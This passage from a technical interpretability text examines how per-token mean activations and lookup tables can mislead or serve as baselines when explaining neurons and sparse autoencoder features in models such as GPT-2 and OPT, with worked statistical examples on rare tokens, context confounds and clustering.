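A large lookup table can be replaced by a simpler question, such as whether the current token contains a digit. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests of this kind for the neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2. Some labels came from the spelling of vocabulary items, others from spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. For a label $y$ that is 1 at a fraction $\beta$ of the positions and 0 elsewhere, they computed the reduction in variance

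$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(a)}.$$

This is the formula for $R$ with two groups of positions instead of $K$ items. The chance level falls to $1/(N-1)$, which is negligible for any sizeable corpus, but the test misses differences within each group. Suppose a neuron responds equally to " Tokyo" and " Osaka", which are equally rare, and to no other token. A test for " Tokyo" explains only about half of the neuron's variance, whereas a lookup table explains all of it. A label that depends only on the current token cannot score higher than $R$.

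Among the universal neurons, the most common family was the early-layer detectors of single words and word pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons. To count as universal, a neuron needed counterparts in the other copies of the model that matched it much better than random mixtures of neurons did. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium met this criterion. For most of the others, the inputs to the nonlinearity had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, without the rare high values expected of a detector. So there is little reason to think that unigram neurons are the most common type in the whole model.

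A neuron in the first layer may not depend mainly on the current token either. In GPT-2, attention runs before the first neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) analyzes the first attention layer of GPT-2 small to find neurons that respond to the surrounding text.

Many unigram neurons have near duplicates that respond to the same string. Gurnee and colleagues compared the duplicates' activations when the string was a whole word ("an"), at the start of a longer word ("anagram") or in the middle of one ("gigantism"). Some duplicates activated similarly in all three cases and others did not. These differences may explain why a model has neurons that detect a token its embedding already identifies. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons act as an extended embedding, with room for information about the token that the original vector lacks.

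For 18 of the 26 letters, one of these universal neurons responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Token means record both responses, while a yes/no label for the single letter would miss the weaker ones. The same tests, run with the labels shifted by one position, also found neurons that respond to the previous token.

### Why detectors of rare tokens get low scores

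Variance explained is not a good measure of how reliably a neuron detects its token, because it depends on how often the token occurs. Take a neuron that outputs 5 on average at its token and 0 on average everywhere else, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in both cases. If the token makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, then

$$R = \frac{25\,p(1-p)}{25\,p(1-p) + 0.09}.$$

| Token's share of the text | Occurrences per million tokens | Variance explained |
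|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 96% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.28% |

The neuron detects the token equally well in every row. If the noise is bell-shaped, a cut-off at 2.5 is more than eight standard deviations from both averages and almost never misclassifies a position. The score falls as the token gets rarer because there are fewer large activations, while the small fluctuations at all the other positions still add up. When the token makes up 0.01% of the text, the current token explains less of this near-perfect detector's variance than the 5% it would explain by chance for unrelated data in a corpus of one million tokens with 50,000 different items.

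A low $R$ is therefore weak evidence that a neuron depends on context, because the neuron may be a detector of a rare token with some background noise. A fixed cut-off on the score also picks out detectors of common tokens more readily than equally good detectors of rare ones, so the tests on GPT-2 may have found more of the former.

$R$ also depends on the activation function. If a ReLU neuron outputs 5 at one token and exactly zero at all others, $R$ is 100% however rare the token is. A GELU neuron that responds to the same token has small nonzero outputs at the other positions, and its $R$ can be far lower. Differences in $R$ between models with different activation functions therefore partly reflect these small outputs.

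### Token detectors in OPT

Looking only at whether a neuron is on or off avoids the background noise. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* for OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than five million tokens of encyclopedia articles, online discussions, mathematics problems and code. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron is on when its activation isn't zero.

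For each neuron in the lower half of a model, they counted how many different tokens it takes to cover at least 95% of the positions where the neuron is on. They repeated the count for sequences of two and three tokens. It generally took fewer tokens or sequences in larger models, and in the largest models one to five were enough for a substantial proportion of neurons.

But such a neuron could still ignore most occurrences of these items. To count as a token detector, it also had to respond to them reliably:

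1. Take the neurons for which one to five items cover at least 95% of the activations.
2. For each neuron, keep only the items at which it is on at least 95% of the time.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining items still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The " Tokyo" neuron shows why the second step matters. If it outputs 20 at 500 occurrences of "the" and 6 at all 50 occurrences of " Tokyo", these two items cover all its activations. But it activates at only 1% of the occurrences of "the", so the second step removes that item. This leaves " Tokyo", with 9% of the activations, and the neuron fails the test. If the neuron instead outputs 0.2 at every "the", it passes as a detector of both items, because the test doesn't take into account that its response to " Tokyo" is 30 times as strong.

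The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, more than the smaller ones. This is still a small part of the network, because a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. Most detectors respond to several spellings or forms of a word. One, for example, activates on " weather", " Weather", "weather" and "Weather", and another on forms of "he", "him" and "himself". Because each form is a separate vocabulary item, these neurons have several high rows in their token profiles, but they are about as close to a one-word neuron as the tokenizer allows.

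In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer first rises and then falls. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, the first layer already has many detectors, and the number per layer then rises or falls steadily in each of three stages. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not.

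Factors other than model size also matter. The 350-million-parameter model has no neurons that stay off throughout the corpus, and its activations aren't concentrated on a few tokens as they are in the other models. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stay off. Voita and colleagues point out that the 350-million-parameter model applies layer normalization after the attention and MLP blocks instead of before them. Where a model applies layer normalization may therefore determine whether it has token detectors.

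Some neurons may also qualify as detectors by chance. The definition sets no minimum number of activations, so a neuron that activates once in five million tokens, on an item that occurs once, passes all three steps. Voita and colleagues found that neurons in larger models activate less often, so chance detectors could contribute to the increase in detectors with model size. Chance can't explain the detectors of "weather" or "school", which are common words.

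Token frequency affects this test too, though less than it affects $R$. Suppose a neuron is on at every occurrence of its token and at one in 100,000 other positions. If the token makes up 1% of the text, it accounts for 99.9% of the neuron's activations. If it makes up 0.01%, it accounts for only 91%, and the neuron fails the test.

Very frequent special tokens can distort the result in the other direction. Voita and colleagues left out the marker at the beginning of each text because it caused most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues excluded it too, along with padding and line breaks, when they computed correlations between neurons. If the marker is included, a neuron can have a high $R$ simply because its activation is extreme at the start of every text.

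### The lookup table as a baseline

A lookup table is also a useful baseline that other explanations of a neuron should beat. To score GPT-4's explanations, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 use only the explanation to predict each neuron's activations on new text. The main score, as Atkinson and Feucht describe, was the correlation between predicted and true activations. A lookup table also predicts activations, so it can be scored the same way.

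The explanations generally scored low, and scores fell in deeper layers. For neurons in layer 10, the average was 0.147, even on a mixture of random text and text chosen because it activates the neuron strongly. On its own, a low score could mean that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or that there was none. If a token lookup table does much better than the explanation, the neuron's activity depends on the current token in a way the explanation missed. If the explanation does much better, that suggests the neuron responds to context, as with the simile neurons that the team found by comparing explanations with token baselines.

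Suppose such a neuron outputs 4 at " like" when the word introduces a simile, as in "ran like the wind", and 0 when it doesn't, as in "would like tea". If one in ten occurrences introduces a simile, the token mean is 0.4. " Like" may still be at the top of the token profile, which would make the neuron look like a detector of that word. The lookup table predicts 0.4 at every occurrence, so it is too low by 3.6 at the similes and too high by 0.4 elsewhere. An explanation that mentions similes could predict the activation correctly at every occurrence. One can also look for such neurons without an explanation, by listing the positions where the activation most exceeds the token mean and reading the surrounding text.

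A lookup table for GPT-2 XL can hold about 50,000 numbers per neuron, while an explanation is a sentence or two. An explanation that only matches the table's score has still captured most of the table's useful content in a much shorter form. But the table's entries for rare tokens can be very noisy, so a slightly higher score for the explanation doesn't prove that the neuron depends on context.

### Estimates for sparse autoencoder features

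Much of the recent work on token dependence concerns sparse autoencoder features, which researchers hoped would be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied RES-JB, a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They ran each vocabulary item through the model with only the start marker before it and recorded which features activated. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild the model's vectors for common single tokens, and that almost 70% do so for common token pairs.

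Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation is that an autoencoder learns from the same uneven text as the model. Common tokens and short phrases occur so often that rebuilding their vectors accurately reduces the training error more than representing a rare idea would. This explanation holds only if the current token and the tokens just before it largely determine the vector. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this too, and found that throughout GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone generally produced a vector similar to the one from the full text.

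They then added a lookup table to the autoencoder. It stores a vector for each vocabulary item, so the features only need to represent what the token doesn't predict. The entries start as the model's vectors for each token run alone, rather than as averages over a corpus, and training adjusts them. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table rebuilt the model's vectors as well as those without it, using about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token run alone. The table also helped in a preliminary test on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, although those autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens.

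Far fewer features in the same family of autoencoders count as single-token features under a stricter definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the 20 strongest activations in each feature's public record. To qualify, a feature needed at least 60% of these activations to fall on forms of one word, the highest activation had to exceed the second by at least 30% of its own value, and the token had to begin a word. Only 364 features in GPT-2 small qualified, 91% of them in the first layer. The paper reports this as 1.48% of features, but it divides the total for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. The 364 features are 0.12% of the 294,912 across all layers.

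The criteria account for much of the gap. Without the requirement that the token begin a word, the count rises from 364 to 4,227. The rule about the highest activation may also exclude good detectors. If the 20 entries are separate occurrences, a feature that outputs exactly 5 at every " Tokyo" fails because its highest and second-highest activations are equal. Cho and colleagues also report fewer single-token features in larger models, but the size of the decline is unclear. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they give 0.47% overall and 0.50% in the first layer. If both are counts divided by the size of one layer, this is impossible, because the overall count would include the first layer's.

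A third measure is the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, ranked by mean activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies it to the features that rank highest as candidates for representing reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of these features had more than half of their activation on their top 30 tokens. The median share ranged from 0.265 in one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.735 in one layer of the 12-billion-parameter version. These two medians come from different datasets, and for the same model and layer, shares were generally lower on s1K than on General Inquiry CoT, the other collection of reasoning texts.

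## What differences in context do to the average

The simile neuron's token mean of 0.4 for " like" assumed that one occurrence in ten introduces a simile. In a collection of poems, where perhaps half of them do, the mean would be 2. Every token mean depends on the corpus in this way. Sort the occurrences of item $v$ into kinds of context, and write $p(c \mid v)$ for the fraction that falls into kind $c$ and $m_{v,c}$ for the neuron's average activation there. Then

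$$m_v = \sum_c p(c \mid v)\, m_{v,c}.$$

The fractions come from the corpus, and the averages $m_{v,c}$ reflect how the neuron responds. Two tokens can have different means because the neuron responds to them differently or because they appear in different kinds of text, and the token profile doesn't show which.

### A medical neuron that looks like a word detector

One of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 is active in medical text, such as abstracts of biomedical papers, but not in other text. Suppose, to simplify, that such a neuron outputs 2 at every position in medical text and 0 everywhere else, whatever the current token is. Suppose also that 5% of the corpus is medical, and that the share of occurrences in medical text is 90% for " tumor", 60% for " patient" and 5% for " the". The token means are then 1.8, 1.2 and 0.1.

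Each token's mean is twice the fraction of its occurrences that are in medical text. The profile therefore ranks the vocabulary by how medical each token is, which makes the neuron look like a detector of medical vocabulary. A larger corpus doesn't correct this, because the ranking isn't due to chance and more text only makes it more exact.

A reader of this profile would identify the topic correctly but predict the neuron's activity badly. They would expect the neuron to be off at " the" in a medical paper, where it outputs 2, and on at " tumor" in a novel, where it outputs 0.

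### Giving every token the same mix of contexts

Demographers face a similar problem when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and a country with few. They calculate what each country's death rate would be if both had the same age structure. The equivalent for token means is to replace the fractions $p(c \mid v)$, which differ between tokens, with fixed weights $w_c$:

$$m_v^{\text{std}} = \sum_c w_c\, m_{v,c}.$$

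With weights of 5% for medical text and 95% for everything else, " tumor", " patient" and " the" all have a mean of $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.1$, so the apparent preference for medical words disappears. A detector that outputs 2 at every " tumor" in any kind of text would keep its mean of 2.

The weights matter if the neuron's response depends on the token and the context together. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 at token A in medical text, 1 at token B in non-medical text, and 0 otherwise. With 5% medical text, the standardised means are 0.15 for A and 0.95 for B. With an even mix, they are 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Neither ranking is wrong, but the separate averages $m_{v,c}$ are more informative here than any single number.

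A bigger problem is that some tokens never occur in some contexts. If every " carcinoma" in the corpus is in a medical text, its average in other text is undefined. One can still compare tokens within medical text, where " carcinoma" and " the" both have an average of 2. This shows that the neuron doesn't distinguish between them there, but not how it would respond to " carcinoma" in a novel. Another option is to fit a model in which each activation is the sum of a token effect and a context effect, and use it to estimate the missing average. But this assumes that the token has the same effect in every context, which is often what one is trying to find out. An experimenter can instead put the token into a new context and run the language model on it.

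The standardised mean may be imprecise even with a few occurrences in the rarer context. If 45 of 50 occurrences of " tumor" are in medical text, the other five can get 95% of the weight. If activations vary equally in both contexts, the result is then only as precise as a plain average of about 5.5 occurrences.

Standardising also corrects only for contexts the analyst has labelled. If the neuron responds to text about cancer rather than to medical text in general, " tumor" will still rank above " patient", because medical texts that mention tumors are more often about cancer. Finer categories would fix this, but more tokens would then have no occurrences in some categories.

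### Word senses and word pieces

The same formula applies to a word with several meanings. In the earlier invented example, the GELU neuron output 1.40 at " bank" in a text about a river and −0.10 in a text about savings. If one in ten occurrences refers to a river, the token mean is 0.05, and " bank" will be far down the list. If half do, the mean is 0.65. Neither mean equals the neuron's output at any actual occurrence.

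Separating the senses requires labels, and labels based on whole sentences can be misleading. A person labels a sentence after reading all of it, but at each token the model can use only that token and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", the model processes " bank" before " river", so a neuron can respond to the meaning at " bank" only if it is clear from the earlier text. Some occurrences labeled "river" will therefore have low activations because the model had too little information at that point, even if the neuron does respond to rivers.

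Word pieces cause a similar problem. The token "an", without a leading space, is sometimes a whole word and sometimes part of a longer word such as "gigantism". Suppose a neuron outputs 3 at the whole word and 0 inside longer words. If one in ten occurrences of "an" is the whole word, its token mean is 0.3. The token " an", with a leading space, is usually the whole word, so its mean is close to 3. The two rows look very different although the neuron responds to the same word in both.

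Gurnee and colleagues broke down the activations of their unigram neurons by whole words, beginnings of words and later pieces, which makes such differences visible. When the model processes the "an" of "anagram", it has no access to the letters that follow. If a neuron responds differently to "an" as a word and "an" as the beginning of one, the difference must come from the earlier text or from grouping different tokens together, such as "an" with and without a leading space.

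### The previous token

Suppose the comma neuron in GPT-2 outputs 3 when the previous token contains a comma and 0 otherwise. If 60% of occurrences of " but" follow a comma, compared with 20% for " and" and 1% for " of", the neuron's average activations on these tokens are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.03. These averages make it look like a conjunction detector.

A simple check is to group the activations by the previous token instead of the current one. This only requires replacing $t_i$ with $t_{i-1}$ in the program that computes the sums. In the new profile, every token that contains a comma has a mean of 3 and every other token has a mean of 0, so the previous token explains all of the neuron's variance.

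Gurnee and colleagues used shifted yes/no tests to find previous-token neurons, which were most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0. A ranked list from one of these layers is therefore more likely to need this check than one from the first two.

Conversely, the shifted profile can make a neuron that responds to the current token look as if it responds to the previous one. A detector of " York" will have " New" near the top of its shifted profile, because " New" often comes before " York". Comparing how much variance the current and previous tokens each explain usually shows which one the neuron responds to. The current token predicts the " York" detector's activation almost perfectly. The previous token predicts it less well, because " New" is also followed by many other words, at which the detector is off.

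### Topic, language and dialect

Topics are harder to test for than commas, because no simple rule identifies them. Gurnee and colleagues used texts from the Pile, a large corpus that labels each text by source. They also used a statistical model to group texts by topic, then labelled the topics by hand. They found many neurons that respond to particular kinds of text, including many that are always active in non-English text. They think these labels miss many other interpretable neurons.

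The token profile of a neuron that is active in all non-English text would mostly list foreign words and word pieces. It might also include " die", which is both an English verb and a German article. Its position in the list would depend on how much German the corpus contains.

They also found neurons that activate most strongly on the names of places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. The names of Japanese cities occur mainly in texts about Japan, so a neuron with " Tokyo" and " Osaka" at the top of its list could be responding to the names or to the subject. Comparing its activations on the names with those on other words in the same texts would help to show which.

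Researchers can also find topic neurons without averaging over a corpus, as Gibson did for the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*. Six of the layer's twelve attention heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text, and their attention scores depend only weakly on which tokens that text contains. These heads come close to taking a weighted average of the earlier text.

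What complicates the calculation is the softmax. A head divides each token's score by the sum of all the scores, so the contribution of one token depends on all the others. For the six heads, however, this sum stays fairly stable within a text and is similar across most texts. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" with an average share of common function words, and used the result as a constant for all other texts. The rest came from the weights:

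1. Fix the current token as " the" and put it in the middle of the model's context window.
2. For each neuron, compute how much each vocabulary item adds to or subtracts from the neuron's input, through the six heads, when it occurs earlier in the text.
3. Rank these contributions by size, ignoring their signs, and keep the neuron if the 20th largest exceeds a threshold. The threshold was low enough for at least 100 neurons to pass.
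4. Read off the items with the highest and lowest contributions.

If $C_j(t)$ is the contribution of item $t$ to neuron $j$ and $k_i$ is the weight that the heads give to position $i$, the total input from the six heads is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\, C_j(t_i).$$

For neuron 704, the items with the highest contributions include "favour", "centre", "whilst", "BBC" and "UK". Those with the lowest include "favor", "center", "gotten", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron activates in Commonwealth English but not in American English. It was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find a neuron without text that activates it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code.

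Across the selected neurons, the median correlation between the approximate and true contributions of the six heads was 0.95 on 1,000 web texts. The approximation works less well for texts with an unusual share of function words. For example, it underestimates how much the Bible contributes to the input of the neuron for religious texts. These tests had " the" at the current position and covered only what the six heads contribute, so they don't show how accurate the method is at other tokens or how well it predicts a neuron's final activation.

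The token profile of neuron 704 would probably resemble Gibson's list, because "favour" and "whilst" occur mostly in Commonwealth English. But Gibson's list shows how earlier tokens affect the neuron while the current token stays the same, whereas a token profile would have a single value for " the", averaged over both dialects. The profile would not show that the neuron's activation at " the" depends on the text's dialect.

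### Position in the text

Some neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in layers 0 to 2, using a test that Voita and colleagues had developed for OPT. The test measures the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is on, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If $r_k$ is the neuron's firing rate at position $k$, $r$ its overall firing rate and $T$ the length of the texts, then

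$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[r_k \log\frac{r_k}{r} + (1-r_k)\log\frac{1-r_k}{1-r}\right].$$

This score is zero if the firing rate is the same at every position. A neuron that is on throughout the first half of every text and off throughout the second scores $\log 2$, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens and counted neurons with a score above 0.05 as positional. This cut-off excludes some neurons that depend entirely on position, such as one that is on at the first ten positions of every text and off at the rest, which scores 0.03.

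The smaller OPT models often have neurons that switch on and off several times over the length of a text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons have similar patterns, each shifted relative to the next, and together they cover all positions. The larger models have no neurons of this type, but they have neurons with other positional patterns.

The token profile of a positional neuron depends on how the analyst splits the corpus into contexts. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at the first 50 positions of each context and 0 afterwards. If each document starts at position 1, tokens that are common near the start of documents, such as "Abstract" in papers or "import" in code, will have the highest means. If the analyst instead joins all the documents and cuts the result every 512 tokens, the cuts fall at arbitrary places, so position is nearly unrelated to the token and nearly every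 frequent token has a mean of about 0.10. With cuts every 2,048 tokens, the mean would be about 0.02.

### Extreme activations at the first token

The first token of a text can have activations far outside the usual range. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied these "massive activations" in Llama and Qwen models. A few of the numbers in the residual stream can be several orders of magnitude larger than usual. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items triggered massive activations at the first position, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Most of the items that didn't trigger them at the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

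The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to its vector in every text. Sun and colleagues found that this moves the vector towards a direction that one or two early MLPs amplify enormously. In Llama 2 7B, some of the neurons involved have nearly parallel gate and input weight vectors, so their activation is roughly proportional to the square of a single dot product. An input 20 times as large therefore gives an activation about 400 times as large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP as the main source. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to one number in the vector that enters the MLP.

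Most of this research is on the residual stream, so it applies most directly to profiles of hidden-state units like those in the TopK models. But MLP neurons can also have extreme activations. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found them in layer 2 neurons of language models trained to recognise speech.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1,000 at the first position of every 512-token stretch of text and 0 everywhere else. If the text is cut at arbitrary points, the expected mean is about 2 for every token. A very frequent token will have a mean close to this. A token with 50 occurrences has a 9% chance of appearing in a first position at least once, which would make its mean 20 or more. Otherwise, its mean is 0. The tokens with the highest means will therefore be rare ones that happened to come straight after a cut.

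The effect on later layers is less dramatic, but it also makes activations at the first position poor evidence about tokens. Layer normalization scales down the huge values and shrinks almost everything else in the vector to near zero. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting vector is nearly the same for all tokens with massive activations. A neuron in a middle layer therefore receives almost the same input at the start of every text, whichever token is there.

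The simplest solution is to leave the first position out of the averages, as the OPT and GPT-2 studies did with the start marker. Leaving it out can matter for ordinary neurons too, since Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 neurons in GPT-2 that respond to this marker.

Full stops and line breaks are more difficult, because they can also trigger massive activations later in a text. According to Sun and colleagues, some early attention heads attend mostly to the token itself at these positions, so it is treated much like a first token. But not every full stop triggers massive activations. In the example text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports pronounced ones at "Summer" and the first full stop. The token mean for "." can therefore combine many ordinary activations with a few massive ones. Comparing the mean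 with the median would reveal this.

### How much activations vary within an item

A language model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any other variation between occurrences of a token must come from the preceding text or the token's position, so the spread of a token's activations shows that they depend on context.

Suppose one neuron outputs 1 at every occurrence of a token, and another outputs 10 at a tenth of the token's occurrences and 0 at the rest. Both have a mean of 1 for that token, but their standard deviations are 0 and 3, and their medians, maxima and firing rates differ too.

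These four statistics don't show which kind of context the second neuron responds to. They would be the same whether it output 10 throughout a tenth of the documents because of their topic, or at about one occurrence in ten within every document because of the previous token.

The two neurons do differ in how their activations are distributed over documents. If we draw many pairs of occurrences of the item, each pair from a single document, the correlation between the paired activations is 1 for the topic neuron, because the two are always equal, and close to 0 for the previous-token neuron. Computing this correlation requires storing some activations with their document numbers, since the running sums for each item don't record which document an activation came from.

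A low spread at one token doesn't prove that context is irrelevant to the neuron. If " carcinoma" occurs only in medical text, the medical neuron outputs 2 at every occurrence, with a standard deviation of 0 and a firing rate of 100%. A neuron that responded to " carcinoma" itself, regardless of context, could give the same values. The row for " the" is evidence that the medical neuron depends on context, because the mean there is only 0.1 but the maximum is 2. Common words occur in nearly every kind of text, so their rows are useful for finding context dependence, even though they are far from the top of the list.

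### The same neuron in different corpora

Changing the corpus changes the mix of contexts and therefore the token means. The table shows how the medical neuron's token means change if the share of medical text changes but the frequency of each word within medical text and within other text stays the same.

| Share of medical text in the corpus | " tumor" | " patient" | " the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
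| 5% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At 5%, the mean for " tumor" is 18 times the mean for " the". At 50%, it is only twice as high, and in a purely medical corpus the profile is flat. A detector that outputs 2 at every " tumor" would have the same mean for that token in every corpus that contains it. It is therefore useful to compute the profile on two very different corpora. If the means differ a lot, the neuron depends on context, but similar means don't rule this out, because the two corpora may have similar mixes of contexts for the tokens in question.

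The best-known example of a neuron whose apparent meaning changes with the corpus comes from BERT, a language model that reads the text on both sides of each word. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a single corpus seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme differed between Quora questions, Wikipedia and a collection of books. They found an average of 2.5 such patterns per neuron.

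They gave two reasons for the illusion. One is the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text. The other is that common corpora cover only narrow slices of the sentences English allows, so the top sentences from one corpus can share a feature that isn't what the neuron responds to in general. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* cites the result but doesn't repeat the experiment.

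The experiment's "neurons" were dimensions of BERT's hidden state rather than neurons inside an MLP, and it did not involve token means. All the activations came from the special token that BERT uses to represent the whole sentence. This token is the same in every sentence, so all the differences between sentences came from context, and a token profile would have averaged them into a single number.

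## Rare tokens, sampling error and frequency thresholds

Token means can differ by chance even between two corpora with the same mix of texts. If a token occurs only four times, its mean depends on which four contexts the corpus contains, and a similar corpus would contain different ones. These differences are largest for rare tokens, so an unfiltered profile tends to have rare tokens at both ends. That may be why NeuroX's list for a place neuron included "Polonnaruwa" and "Mwangura".

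### The standard error of a token mean

The standard error estimates how far a token mean typically is from the value it would have in an unlimited amount of similar text:

$$\text{SE}_v = \frac{s_v}{\sqrt{n_v}}.$$

Here $s_v$ is the standard deviation of the activations at item $v$, and $n_v$ is the number of times $v$ occurs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many occurrences.

Suppose that 10,000 tokens occur four times each and that a neuron responds to none of them. Its activations on these tokens vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, because contexts differ. Each token mean then has a standard error of 0.5. If the variation is normally distributed, the highest of the 10,000 means is on average about 1.9, or 3.85 standard errors above zero.

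The list might also include one token to which the neuron does respond, with a mean of 1.0 over 400 occurrences. Its standard error is 0.05, so the response is certainly real. But about 230 of the 10,000 other items have a mean above 1.0 by chance. The only real response therefore ranks around 230th, and someone who reads the top 100 will miss it.

The table shows how the highest chance mean falls if all 10,000 items occur more often.

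| Occurrences of each item | Standard error | Highest of 10,000 means by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The number of items affects the highest mean much less than the number of occurrences does. With a million unresponsive items instead of 10,000, the highest mean would be about 4.9 standard errors above zero instead of 3.85.

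### Skewed activations

Real activations are often far from bell-shaped, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 at a random 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere, regardless of the token. The standard deviation is again about 1. Of 10,000 tokens that each occur four times, about 388 will have one activation of 10 and a mean of 2.5, and about six will have two and a mean of 5. Nearly 400 unrelated tokens now rank above the token with a mean of 1.0, and the highest mean is 5 instead of 1.9.

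The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 are skewed in this way, with a long tail of rare, large values. For most other neurons, the inputs to the GELU nonlinearity have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but the activations are still skewed because the GELU maps negative inputs to values near zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

Averaging slowly reduces the skewness, which is 0 for a normal distribution. The skewness of a mean of $n$ independent values is the skewness of a single value divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For the neuron that fires at 1% of positions, a single activation has a skewness of 9.8, and a mean over 100 occurrences has a skewness of about 1. Reducing this below 0.5 takes nearly 400 occurrences.

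Skewed activations can also make the standard error misleading. If an item occurs 40 times, there is a 67% chance that this neuron fires at none of those occurrences. The estimated standard deviation and standard error are then both 0, although the true standard error is 0.16. One remedy is to use a single standard deviation for all items, calculated from their combined within-item variance, but this is too low for items at which the neuron varies more than usual.

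### Why occurrences in the same document count for less

The formula for the standard error treats every occurrence as an independent observation. Occurrences in the same document share a topic, a style and often a whole phrase, so their activations tend to be similar. If an item occurs $m$ times in each of several documents, and two activations at it in the same document have a correlation of $\rho$, its $n$ occurrences are only as informative as

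$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 40 occurrences, 20 in each of two documents, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective count is $40 / 10.5$, or about 4, and the true standard error is more than three times what the usual formula gives. More occurrences in the same two documents would hardly help, since the effective count can never exceed the number of documents divided by $\rho$, which is also 4.

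This kind of clustering is very common. *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) illustrates it with the name of Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler. If a document mentions Noriega with probability $p$, the probability of two mentions would be about $p^2$ if mentions were independent, but it is actually closer to $p/2$.

Church split each article from the Associated Press into two halves, then measured how often a word appears in the second half, both overall and when the first half already contains it. These are some of the results for 1990:

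| Word | In the second half of all articles | In the second half if also in the first |
|---|---|---|
| "Noriega" | 0.79% | 71% |
| "Aristide" | 0.06% | 90% |
| "hostages" | 1.5% | 56% |
| "Kennedy" | 1.2% | 27% |
| "except" | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| "John" | 6.8% | 18% |

Church found that the chance of a word being repeated depends strongly on its content and hardly at all on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally frequent, but "Kennedy" is far more likely to be repeated. Distinctive surnames and technical terms cluster much more than function words and ordinary first names do.

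Rarity alone doesn't make a word cluster. But a rare word appears in few documents to begin with, and if it is also a distinctive name, 40 occurrences may all come from two or three articles. Church studied whole words in news text, but the pieces of a split surname probably cluster too, because they recur whenever the surname does.

For a vocabulary item, Church's second measure is the number of documents that contain the item at least twice divided by the number that contain it at all. An analyst can compute it from the text alone and so find the strongly clustered items before running the model.

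To get a standard error that allows for clustering, one can compare documents rather than occurrences. Write $n_{v,d}$ and $S_{v,d}$ for the item's count and summed activation in document $d$, and $D_v$ for the number of documents that contain it. A standard estimate is

$$\text{SE}_v^2 = \frac{D_v}{D_v - 1} \cdot \frac{\sum_d (S_{v,d} - m_v\, n_{v,d})^2}{n_v^2}.$$

If each document contains the item once, this is the ordinary formula with the usual small-sample correction. The calculation still needs only one pass over the corpus. At the end of each document, the program adds $S_{v,d}^2$, $S_{v,d}\,n_{v,d}$ and $n_{v,d}^2$ to three further running sums, which are enough to calculate the numerator. The estimate is undefined if only one document contains the item and unreliable if only a few do.

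### Standard errors of zero in a published table

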